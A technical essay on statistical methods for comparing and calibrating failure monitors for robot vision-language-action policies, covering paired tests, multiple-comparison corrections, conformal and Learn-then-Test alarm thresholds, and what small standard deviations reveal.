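A median is less sensitive than a mean to one extreme result, so it suits summaries of many benchmarks. With only four benchmarks, the median is the average of the middle two results and can hide a serious weakness. LogpZO has a higher median than the cosine method (73.9 versus 70.8), although it is barely better than guessing with OpenVLA.

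The worst result matters most when one monitor has to work with every policy. SAFE-MLP's lowest score is 73.3, the cosine method's is 69.5 and LogpZO's is 52.9. However, the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the true worst case, and adding benchmarks can lower it but never raise it. Lowest scores, like averages, can be compared fairly only when every method is tested on the same benchmarks.

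Some papers report counts of wins or rankings instead. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* reports the best results on unseen tasks in four of six benchmarks. A method compared with one equally good rival would win at least four of six by chance about a third of the time, though it would beat several such rivals that often less frequently. Counts also omit the size of each win or loss.

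*VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses rankings to support its monitor, FAIL, which is the only method in the top three on nearly all of the paper's real and simulated tasks. The results for individual tasks are more informative than the rankings. FAIL combines two scores, ACC and LLMD. ACC works well where the robot makes rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. LLMD tends to catch more failures where the policy keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. An engineer who knows how her robot usually fails could use these differences to choose between the two scores, even if their averages were identical.

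## Comparing two monitors on the same splits

The engineer may also have to choose between two monitors, such as SAFE-MLP and a simpler method that compares the policy's features with stored examples. When both monitors ran on the same splits, a split that is hard for one is often hard for the other too. This makes it unreliable to choose between them by checking whether their error bars overlap in a results table, as many readers do.

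### Subtracting the difficulty of a split

Suppose two monitors ran on the same three splits, with these invented scores:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Split 2 | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| Split 3 | 88 | 84 | 4 |
| Mean | 78 | 75 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 |

Monitor A scores higher on every split, and by a similar margin, even though the two monitors' one-standard-deviation error bars overlap almost completely. The last column gives the paired differences, which remove whatever made a split easy or hard for both monitors. The standard error of their mean is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$, so the t-interval for the 3-point lead runs from 0.5 to 5.5. If the scores came from six unrelated splits, the standard error of the lead would be 8 points.

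If $r$ is the correlation between the two monitors' scores across splits, the variance of the differences is

$$s_{A-B}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A\,s_B.$$

In the table, $r$ is above 0.99, so nearly all of the variance cancels. Pairing can also reveal more uncertainty. If monitor B had scored 84, 76 and 65 on the three splits, its mean and standard deviation would be the same, but the differences would be −16, 2 and 23, with a standard deviation of 19.5. A results table with only each monitor's mean and standard deviation would be identical in both cases.

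Checking whether error bars overlap is a crude way to compare two monitors, even when they ran on separate splits. Standard deviations don't shrink as runs are added, so bars that show them can overlap however strong the evidence becomes. Confidence intervals shrink with more runs, but requiring that they not overlap is too strict. With many runs and equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the means differ by 3.9 standard errors, although a difference of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level.

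Pairing works only if both monitors are tested on the same unseen tasks and the same rollouts. Using the same seed number doesn't guarantee this. If one program draws a network's initial weights before it draws the tasks, and the other has no network, the same seed can give them different splits.

### SAFE's lead over the best baseline

On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP averages 78.00 and the best baseline, the cosine method, averages 73.93. Gu and colleagues describe both versions of SAFE as 4–5% better than the best baseline. SAFE-MLP leads by 4.1 points and SAFE-LSTM by 3.1 points.

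The published standard deviations give a rough standard error for SAFE-MLP's lead. Treating all runs as independent, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\frac{s_{A,c}^2+s_{B,c}^2}{3}} = 3.97,$$

where $c$ runs over the four pairings of policy and benchmark, each with three runs. The lead is therefore about one standard error. A gap of that size or larger, in one direction or the other, would appear about a third of the time between two equally good monitors. The largest lead on a single benchmark, 13.5 points on SimplerEnv, is 1.6 standard errors.

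The two monitors probably ran on the same splits, so their scores may well be correlated. The tables in *SAFE* don't give the scores for each split, but we can work out how strong the correlation would have to be if we assume it is the same for all four benchmarks.

| Correlation between the monitors | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
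| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few runs, one monitor's paired lead over the other has to reach about 2.6 standard errors before its 95% interval excludes zero. This requires a correlation of about 0.9 between the two monitors' scores across runs. The correlation could be that high because both monitors take the policy's internal features as input, but a trained network and a nearest-neighbor search could also do poorly on different tasks, which would lower it.

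Some pairs of methods in the same table must be almost perfectly correlated. One baseline samples several actions and measures how much they vary, and another does the same for the gripper commands alone. With π0, they score 75.18±5.08 and 75.19±5.08. They evidently measure nearly the same thing, so the standard error of their difference must be far smaller than the 4.1 that independence would imply.

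On the Franka arm, SAFE-MLP scores 64.2 on unseen tasks, and the best baseline, which uses Euclidean distance to stored features, scores 60.3. If we treat the two scores as independent, this 3.9-point lead is 1.1 standard errors. On seen tasks the lead is 6.4 points, or 2.4 standard errors. The evidence for choosing SAFE-MLP is therefore stronger for the tasks it trained on than for the engineer's fourteenth task.

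Park and colleagues, at a second laboratory, compared SAFE-MLP with the cosine method. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy was 13.6 points higher with OpenVLA and 17.8 points higher with π0. These leads are 2.3 and 3.4 standard errors, respectively, if the runs are independent. On VLABench, another set of simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP trailed by 6.3 points. The LIBERO results support Gu and colleagues, although failed rollouts were longer there, which may explain part of SAFE-MLP's lead.

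### Runs that share training tasks

All of these standard errors treat the runs as independent. But every LIBERO-10 run trains on seven of the same ten tasks, so any two runs share at least four training tasks, and 4.9 on average. A task that happens to favor one monitor can therefore shift the difference in the same direction in several runs.

Dietterich compared five significance tests in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998). One of them, the test used in the invented example, was a paired t-test on several random divisions of the data into training and test sets. In some situations it often detected a difference where none existed, and Dietterich concluded that researchers should never use it.

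Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that takes the choice of training data into account. For $J$ runs whose paired differences have a mean of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, it replaces $1/J$ in the variance of the mean with a larger number:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s_d^2.$$

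The extra term corrects two errors. If any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the mean varies more than $1/J$ implies. The measured standard deviation is also too small, because it leaves out variation shared by all the runs. Correcting both errors replaces $\frac{1}{J}$ with $\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. This matches the correction if $\rho$ equals the share of the data used for testing. With three of ten tasks unseen, the correction therefore assumes a correlation of 0.3 without measuring it.

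| Test | Runs | $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ | Standard error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, counting tasks | 3 | 3/7 | 1.5 |
| LIBERO-10, counting rollouts | 3 | 150/210 | 1.8 |
| SimplerEnv, counting tasks | 3 | 1/3 | 1.4 |
| Franka arm, counting tasks | 5 | 3/10 | 1.6 |

The two LIBERO-10 rows differ because the monitor trains on only 60% of the rollouts from its seen tasks but is tested on every rollout from the unseen ones. Counting tasks is more natural here, since rollouts of one task resemble each other, but neither count fits exactly because the correction was designed for data sets of separate examples, not for tasks with many rollouts each.

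In the invented example, the correction raises the standard error from 0.58 to 0.87, and the interval for the lead becomes −0.8 to 6.8. This interval includes zero, so a tie can't be ruled out even though one monitor won all three splits by a steady margin. SAFE-MLP's lead over the cosine method would be only 1.8 standard errors even if the correlation between the two monitors were 0.9.

Additional runs reduce the standard error less than the usual formula implies. The corrected standard error is $0.87\,s_d$ for three LIBERO runs and would fall only to $0.66\,s_d$ with all 120 splits. This limit makes sense for a claim about new tasks but is too pessimistic for a claim about the same ten tasks.

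Testing each task in only one fold doesn't remove the problem, since the training sets still overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold average without bias for every kind of data. The scores from one set of folds aren't enough to separate ordinary variation from the correlation between folds, so an estimate has to assume something about that correlation. digimatchem's *corrected_resampled_ttest* implements the correction, using the average ratio of test to training data when folds differ in size. For LIBERO-10 folds of three, three and four tasks, the correction makes the standard error 1.6 times as large.

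### Thirty seeds and nine alarm settings

*SAFECAST* reports one of the few formal significance tests in this field. It compares SAFE with three variants that also use rollouts with altered scenes or reworded instructions. One variant adds these rollouts to the monitor's training, another adds them to the calibration of its threshold, and the full SAFECAST method adds them to both. The comparison covers two policies in simulation and two on a real robot, with 30 seeds.

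Each monitor runs at nine alarm settings (α), from 0.1 to 0.9. A higher setting lowers the threshold and so produces more alarms. According to the caption of the main results table, the test uses "paired performance at each α threshold". This could mean nine pairs per comparison, one for each setting.

The results at a monitor's nine settings are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same failure scores on the same rollouts. A rollout with a very high score, for example, triggers an alarm at every setting. The published ROC-AUC is also a running total across settings, so the value at 0.5 includes the area added at 0.1 to 0.4.

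In the simulated OpenVLA results, the full method's lead over SAFE, averaged over seeds, ranges from 0.7 points at the lowest setting to 22.3 in the middle. A paired t-test that treated these nine leads as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0001.

*SAFECAST* describes a better test in its appendix. It reduces the nine settings to one area per seed, subtracts the area for SAFE with the same seed, and applies a paired t-test to the differences. For the same comparison, the p-value is 0.0256. Because there are 12 tests (three variants in four experiments), the appendix also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by 12. The p-value is above the corrected limit of 0.0042, so the full method's gain with OpenVLA is not significant.

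It is useful to look at all nine settings because one operator may accept many false alarms and another very few, and a monitor that performs better at only one setting is of limited use. Computing a single area for each seed covers the whole range without counting any setting as a separate experiment. Pairing by seed, using 30 seeds and correcting for 12 tests all make this analysis more careful than a comparison of error bars.

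Nine of the 12 comparisons are statistically significant. Changing only the calibration helps significantly in all four experiments, and the full method does in three. With OpenVLA in simulation, the full method's 20.2-point gain is not significant but the calibration-only variant's 7.7-point gain is, because the larger gain varies much more from seed to seed. If the test used all 30 seeds, the p-values imply that the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 47 points for the full method and 11 for the calibration-only variant. Both gains differ slightly from those in the main results table, so the test may have used fewer seeds, in which case both standard deviations would be smaller.

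The areas in this test also differ from ordinary ROC-AUCs. They match the area under only the part of the curve between the lowest and highest alarm settings, which explains how SAFE can score only 26 with π0 on the real robot. A monitor can gain area because its settings cover a wider range of false-alarm rates. The calibration-only variant keeps SAFE's trained network, yet its area with π0 in simulation rises from 32.7 to 43.8. An ordinary ROC-AUC would not change, because it is computed from the failure scores without a threshold. The test therefore supports a claim about the alarms but gives little evidence on whether the scores separate failures from successes any better.

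For π0 on the real robot, the calibration-only variant has a p-value below $10^{-10}$, although the original and added calibration data together contain only 72 rollouts. If the seeds don't change the evaluation rollouts, a p-value this small means the variant would almost certainly win again on the same rollouts.

### How often one monitor wins

With enough runs, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating the share of paired runs in which method A beats method B, with a bootstrap confidence interval. They call A better only if the lower end of the interval is above 50%, which rules out a tie, and the upper end is above 75%, which means the advantage could be large enough to matter. The 75% threshold is a convention that worked well in their five test problems.

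They simulated three ways of comparing methods:

| Comparison | Finds a difference that isn't there | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum gap | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of 50 paired runs won | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages does badly here because the minimum gap, which Bouthillier and colleagues based on typical published improvements, doesn't depend on the number of runs. A t-test adjusts for the number of runs. A weakness of the share of wins is that it doesn't account for the size of each win.

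Three runs are too few for the bootstrap. If monitor A wins all three, every bootstrap sample also consists of three wins, so the interval for its win rate is 100% to 100%. But when two monitors are equally good, one of them wins all three independent runs a quarter of the time. With six runs, the chance that one wins them all is still 3%.

### Many baselines and many columns

Gu and colleagues compare SAFE with 17 baselines. Their results on unseen tasks contain 69 comparisons between SAFE-MLP and a baseline, counting only the methods that work with each policy. If none of the differences were real, testing each at the 5% level would still produce three or four significant results on average.

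A Bonferroni correction prevents this, but it is nearly impossible to pass with three runs. For 12 tests, the multiplier in the t-interval rises from 4.3 to 15.4 with three runs, but only from 2.0 to 3.1 with 30. Holm's method gives the same protection and is somewhat less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The full SAFECAST method's gain with OpenVLA would fail under Holm's method too, because its limit would be at most 0.025.

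The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Someone who already uses π0 and wants to compare two particular monitors needs only one test. A claim that a monitor beats every baseline on every benchmark involves all the tests.

Comparing a monitor with whichever baseline did best introduces another bias. The best of 17 noisy averages probably overstates that baseline's true performance a little, so the comparison tends to understate the monitor's lead. But SAFE-MLP is itself the better of two versions, which biases the comparison in its favor.

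Park and colleagues compare their monitor with 12 baselines and print the best result in each column in bold. On unseen VLABench tasks, their monitor has the bolded balanced accuracy, 71.3%, and the cosine method reaches 70.4%. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 3.5 and 7.2 points, the standard error of this 0.9-point lead is 4.6 points if the runs are independent. In the text, they emphasize their 7.2-point lead over SAFE-MLP, although the cosine method was a stronger baseline on those tasks.

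Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP ranks first in three settings (OpenVLA, SimplerEnv and the Franka arm), fourth with π0, and tenth of 19 methods with π0-FAST. But only 4.9 points separate first place from tenth there, and most of the methods in between have standard deviations of 5 to 9 points.

With enough unseen tasks, a bootstrap can show how uncertain a ranking is. Researchers resample the tasks many times and rank all the monitors again on each sample. They can then report, for example, that a monitor came first in 45% of the samples and between first and sixth in 95%. Using the same tasks for every monitor preserves the pairing, so two monitors whose scores always rise and fall together from task to task can still have a clear order.

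## Alarm thresholds set on seen tasks

The engineer still has to set an alarm threshold for whichever monitor she chooses. ROC-AUC doesn't help with this, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and her robot will use only one. If that threshold is too low for her task, the robot will keep stopping during attempts that would have succeeded.

Even a monitor that ranks rollouts perfectly within each task can raise useless alarms. The monitor in the earlier example scores cloth rollouts at 0.1 or 0.2 and drawer rollouts at 0.5 or 0.6. A threshold of 0.15 is ideal for the cloth task, but it triggers an alarm on every drawer rollout, so the false-alarm rate for that task is 100%.

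False alarms matter most when the policy rarely fails. If it fails in 15% of rollouts and the monitor catches 60% of those failures with a false-alarm rate of 20%, about 35% of alarms are genuine. If the false-alarm rate rises to 37%, that share falls to 22%.

### How conformal calibration works

Many recent monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a way to turn any model's rough measure of uncertainty into one with a guaranteed error rate. For a false-alarm rate it needs only successful rollouts. The simplest version, which Podolinsky and colleagues call max-conformal, has four steps:

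1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Take the highest failure score in each one, since a single step over the threshold is enough to raise an alarm.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.

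With 13 calibration successes and a 15% false-alarm target, the threshold is the 12th lowest score, because $14 \times 0.85 = 11.9$, which rounds up to 12. One calibration score lies above it.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If a new successful rollout arises in the same way as the 13 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 14th among the 14 rollouts. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/14, or 14.3%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or on how good the monitor is. A monitor that outputs random numbers has the same guarantee, although it will catch few failures.

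The old and new rollouts must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. New attempts at the same tasks, in the same proportions and with the same policy, roughly satisfy this condition, but attempts at a new task generally don't.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new rollout. With 20 successes and a 5% target, the formula gives a threshold equal to the 20th lowest score, and a new success lands above it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the 19th lowest score, because 19 is 95% of 20, and a new success would land above it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a monitor that tracks the objects in a scene, omits the "+1" and accordingly describes its error level as approximate.

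The number of calibration successes also limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be. Even if the threshold is set at the highest of $n$ calibration scores, a new success exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% target needs at least 19 successes. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 for each task.

Gu and colleagues use a version called functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes over time. At each timestep, the threshold is the average score of successful rollouts plus a margin wide enough that a new successful rollout should stay below the threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. This version also requires exchangeable rollouts.

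### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

The 14.3% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, with new calibration rollouts each time. But an engineer calibrates once and keeps that threshold. If her 13 successes happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as she uses it.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the error rate for a fixed calibration set. With $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

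$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l).$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains where the Beta distribution comes from. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the $k$-th lowest of $n$ such numbers has a Beta distribution.

For 13 successes and a 15% target, $l = 2$ and the true rate follows a Beta(2, 12) distribution, with a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 9.0 points. The true rate exceeds the 15% target in about 40% of calibration sets and exceeds 31% in one out of 20. These figures apply to familiar tasks when every assumption holds. They are realistic for a physical robot, since Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 calibration successes in each of their real-robot runs.

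The table shows how the distribution changes with more successes, always for a 15% target.

| Calibration successes | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 15% | Chance of exceeding 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14.3% | 9.0 | 40% | 23% |
| 40 | 14.6% | 5.5 | 43% | 16% |
| 80 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 1.1 | 49% | under 0.1% |

More calibration data makes the overshoots smaller but slightly more frequent, because the mean moves closer to the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) similarly notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a calibration set produces a large overshoot. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, far more than robotics laboratories usually collect.

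The measured false-alarm rate varies more than the true one because the test set is also finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured rate follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which reflects random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. The surgical experiment tests 20 successes per task, so a single false alarm changes a task's measured rate by 5 percentage points.

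Li and colleagues set their step counter to raise an alarm when a rollout lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration rollouts. On a familiar sorting task, it raised false alarms on 16.1% of the successful test rollouts, about three times the intended 5%. The cause could be an unlucky calibration set or a real difference between the calibration and test rollouts.

The guarantee is an average over tasks as well. If ten tasks are equally common, an overall false-alarm rate of 15% could mean no false alarms on eight of them and 75% on the other two. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe, remedies this but requires a separate set of successes for every task.

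### What happens on new tasks

Gu and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on seen tasks. For unseen tasks, they then plot the share of successes without an alarm against the target share. SAFE's false-alarm rates stay close to the target with OpenVLA on LIBERO and with the reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, but exceed it in the other three experiments (π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO, and π0-FAST on the Franka arm). No baseline stays close to the target in all five experiments either.

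On unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP has a higher ROC-AUC with π0-FAST than with OpenVLA. Yet it misses its false-alarm target with π0-FAST and roughly meets it with OpenVLA.

All of these plots come from seed 0, so a different draw of unseen tasks might move an experiment from one group to the other. Gu and colleagues attribute the misses to differences between the calibration and test tasks, which is the most likely explanation. Using the same rollouts to choose both the settings and the threshold could also make the threshold slightly too low, even for familiar tasks.

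Podolinsky and colleagues provide actual rates from their 14 LIBERO-X runs. The table shows the results for their monitor, VLA-TuG, with max-conformal thresholds.

| Target | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Runs that met the target, seen | Runs that met the target, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 ± 4.4 | 15.6 ± 12.3 | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 19.2 ± 7.2 | 37.2 ± 13.8 | 57% | 21% |
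| 30% | 28.6 ± 7.9 | 56.9 ± 13.4 | 57% | 0% |
| 50% | 46.1 ± 6.2 | 79.2 ± 13.2 | 71% | 0% |

On seen tasks, the method works as the theory predicts. Each run has 66 to 90 calibration successes and a similar number of test successes. With 80 of each and a 20% target, the Beta-binomial distribution has a mean of 19.8% and a standard deviation of 6.2 points, close to the measured 19.2 ± 7.2. It also implies that about 58% of runs should meet the target, and 57% did. Podolinsky and colleagues treat this 57% as a weakness of max-conformal thresholds. It is a weakness for anybody who needs a limit that holds in nearly every run, but it does not indicate a calibration error.

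On unseen tasks, the average false-alarm rate at the 20% target nearly doubles, and only three of the 14 runs meet the target. Chance in the calibration set can't explain such a large increase. Successful rollouts of unseen tasks evidently get higher failure scores than successful rollouts of seen ones. Collecting more successes on seen tasks would make the threshold more precise for those tasks, but wouldn't adjust it for the higher scores on unseen ones.

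The functional version that SAFE uses does somewhat better at the 20% target, with 30.7 ± 11.1% false alarms on unseen tasks, but it also meets the target in only three runs. The percentages for unseen tasks are rough because the 14 runs contain only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks.

### Certifying a threshold with Learn-then-Test

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but places no limit on missed failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a method that can limit several kinds of error at once. It also replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for most calibration sets. Podolinsky and colleagues apply it to VLA-TuG as follows:

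1. List 181 candidate thresholds and choose two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum share $\beta$ of failures to catch before they happen.
2. For each candidate, start from the assumption that it misses at least one of the targets.
3. Count its false alarms among the calibration successes and its late or missed alarms among the calibration failures. Calculate how likely such low counts would be if the true error rates were exactly at their limits, and keep the larger of the two probabilities as the p-value.
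4. Accept a candidate only if its p-value is small enough. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one that catches the most calibration failures early.
5. If no candidate passes, abstain and return no threshold.

A Bonferroni correction for 181 candidate thresholds would be very strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead recommend testing candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first that fails, which needs no correction if there is a single starting point. For VLA-TuG, the acceptable thresholds are in the middle of the list, because low ones raise too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start at 40 points in the list and divide the permitted 10% chance of error equally among them, so each gets 0.25%.

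Under Learn-then-Test, there is at least a 90% probability that every accepted threshold meets both targets on rollouts exchangeable with the calibration set. This requires a wide safety margin. With 80 successes and a 20% target, a candidate passes the false-alarm test only if it raises at most 6 false alarms (7.5%), whereas the max-conformal threshold would allow 15. With 13 successes, even a candidate with no false alarms fails, because a true rate of 20% would produce that result 5.5% of the time. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore do not report Learn-then-Test results for their real robot.

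The next table compares the methods on the same 14 runs. At the 20% false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test also had to certify that the monitor catches at least 35% of failures early.

| | Max-conformal, 20% target | Learn-then-Test, 20% target | Max-conformal, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a threshold | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| False alarms, seen tasks | 19.2% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| False alarms, unseen tasks | 37.2% | 15.5% | 15.6% |
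| Failures caught early, seen tasks | 72.9% | 58.1% | 53.4% |
| Failures caught early, unseen tasks | 61.8% | 37.0% | 35.3% |

All seven certified runs met both targets on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, five of the seven met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target. Across false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the share of certified runs that met the target on unseen tasks ranged from 40% to 86%. At a 10% false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test certified no runs.

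Max-conformal thresholds do worse at the same nominal target, but most of the difference seems to come from the safety margin. Max-conformal with a 10% target has nearly the same false-alarm and early-detection rates as Learn-then-Test with a 20% target. The comparison is imperfect because one column averages 14 runs and the other only the seven that passed. Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks, so even a certified threshold can fail there.

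The ability to abstain is a more distinctive advantage. Abstaining warns an engineer before deployment that her data cannot support the rates she wants, whereas max-conformal returns a usable threshold from 13 successes at a 15% target without warning her. The number of abstentions in this experiment is hard to interpret by itself, though, because Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest detection target that at least half of the runs could certify. A lower target might have produced fewer abstentions.

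Limiting both kinds of error also sets a lower bound on the share of alarms that are genuine. This bound depends on how often the policy fails. For the 20% and 35% targets, it is 70.7% on LIBERO-X, where the policy fails 58% of the time. With a policy that fails 15% of the time, the same targets guarantee only 24%.

### Calibrating for the fourteenth task

The Franka arm is one of the three experiments in which SAFE exceeded its target false-alarm rate, so the engineer should expect a threshold calibrated on the old tasks to produce more false alarms than its target on her new task. Her most direct remedy is to record successful attempts at the fourteenth task and calibrate on those alone. With thirteen successes and a 15% target, her false-alarm rate would follow the Beta(2, 12) distribution, which is an imprecise estimate but applies to the right task. The calibration would no longer apply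 if she later changed the policy, the objects or the lighting.

*SAFECAST* adds altered rollouts to the calibration set. This can help if the alterations resemble what the robot later encounters, but it does not restore the formal guarantee because the method does not assume that altered and original rollouts are exchangeable.

A guarantee for new tasks would have to treat whole tasks as the units of calibration. If three tasks kept out of training were random draws from the same population as future tasks, one successful attempt at each would give three calibration scores, so the lowest possible false-alarm target would be 25%. Recording more attempts at the same three tasks would not lower it.

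### What to report about a threshold

A monitor's actual false-alarm rate can differ from its target, so a paper should also report the actual rate on each split. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy averaged over targets of 15, 20 and 25%, but not the resulting false-alarm rates in their main tables. Their monitor's 71.3% on unseen VLABench tasks could mean that it catches 63% of failures with a 20% false-alarm rate, or 88% with a 45% rate. Its 97.2% on the unseen kitchen tasks is more informative, because a score that high requires an average false-alarm rate below 6%, well under the targets.

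Papers should report the share of splits that met the target alongside the average rate, because an average of 20% could come from ten splits at 20%, or from five at 5% and five at 35%. When calculating that share, runs that reuse the same unseen tasks should count as one split. If a method can abstain, papers should also report its number of abstentions alongside its success rate.

Readers also need to know the number of calibration successes in each run. If the target false-alarm rate is 15%, a measured rate of 25% on familiar tasks would be unsurprising with 13 calibration successes. With 1,000 calibration successes and a large test set, the same rate would suggest a mistake in the procedure or a change in the rollouts.

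## What a small spread shows about stability

Some researchers treat a small standard deviation as evidence that a monitor is stable. Gu and colleagues do this in an appendix to *SAFE*, where they list each method's mean and standard deviation on each benchmark. They say large standard deviations are normal here because each run splits the tasks differently and failures are harder to detect on some tasks than on others. They report that SAFE has high averages and relatively low standard deviations on all benchmarks, which they take as a sign of "strong and also stable performance".

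Gu and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the full table and stating that the splits changed between runs, because readers need both to check the claim.

If the spread comes mainly from task difficulty, as in their explanation of the large standard deviations, a monitor can have a low standard deviation because its runs happened to draw tasks of similar difficulty. A small spread therefore may not show that the monitor is stable. Comparing SAFE with the baselines avoids much of this problem if every method ran on the same splits.

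### SAFE's standard deviations next to the baselines'

The table covers unseen tasks. Its last column counts only baselines that score higher than SAFE-MLP or at most 5 points lower.

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | Median standard deviation of the baselines | Baselines with a smaller one than SAFE-MLP | The same, among baselines with similar or better scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 ± 5.4 | 4.4 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 1 |
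| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4 ± 5.7 | 8.7 | 3 of 17 | 1 of 10 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 11.6 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 9 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 14.8 | 1 of 13 | none to compare |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 64.2 ± 5.9 | 4.8 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 2 |

SAFE-MLP's spread is low for π0-FAST on LIBERO and for SimplerEnv, about average for π0, and higher than that of most baselines for OpenVLA and the real robot. Across all five columns, the baseline has a smaller standard deviation than SAFE-MLP in 30 of 69 comparisons, and a smaller one than SAFE-LSTM in 28 of 69. The claim therefore doesn't hold on every benchmark.

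SAFE-MLP's standard deviation compares better on seen tasks, where 23 of 69 baseline entries have a smaller one. On the Franka arm, its standard deviation of 2.6 is the lowest in the column.

The last column of the table is arguably a fairer test, because Gu and colleagues described high averages and low spreads together. In that column, SAFE-MLP has the smaller standard deviation in 14 of 22 comparisons, but nine of the 14 come from π0-FAST on LIBERO. On the Franka arm, the two baselines with scores similar to SAFE-MLP's both vary slightly less.

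### Small spreads at 50 and near 100

Cluster entropy has the smallest standard deviation in the OpenVLA column. This baseline samples ten actions, groups similar ones, and treats a large number of groups as a sign of uncertainty. Its ROC-AUC is 51.44 ± 1.01, so it is consistently close to guessing. On the Franka arm, a method based on token probabilities has the smallest standard deviation, with a ROC-AUC of 48.6 ± 3.0. A monitor that gave every rollout the same score would have a ROC-AUC of 50 in every run and a standard deviation of zero.

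Scores near 100 also have little room to vary. With 60 failures and 90 successes, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points at a ROC-AUC of 80, 2.0 at 95 and 0.9 at 99. Three baselines that measure distances between features show the same pattern on seen LIBERO tasks. They average 92 to 94 with π0-FAST, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.4, and 76 to 77 with π0, with standard deviations of 6.2 to 8.6. However, π0 also fails less often, which adds noise to its scores.

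A perfect score has no spread, whatever produced it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes 500 rollouts of LIBERO-Spatial, another LIBERO task set. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the number of steps alone predicted failure with a ROC-AUC of 100%. A monitor that checks whether successive plans agree also reached 100% when it could use the whole rollout. Rollout length might explain the monitor's score, but retraining or redrawing the tasks could hardly reveal this.

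### How different two standard deviations have to be

Three runs say little about which of two monitors varies more. Suppose two monitors are equally stable, their scores follow bell curves, and each has three independent runs. The chance that the larger standard deviation is at least $r$ times the smaller one is

$$P = \frac{2}{1+r^2}.$$

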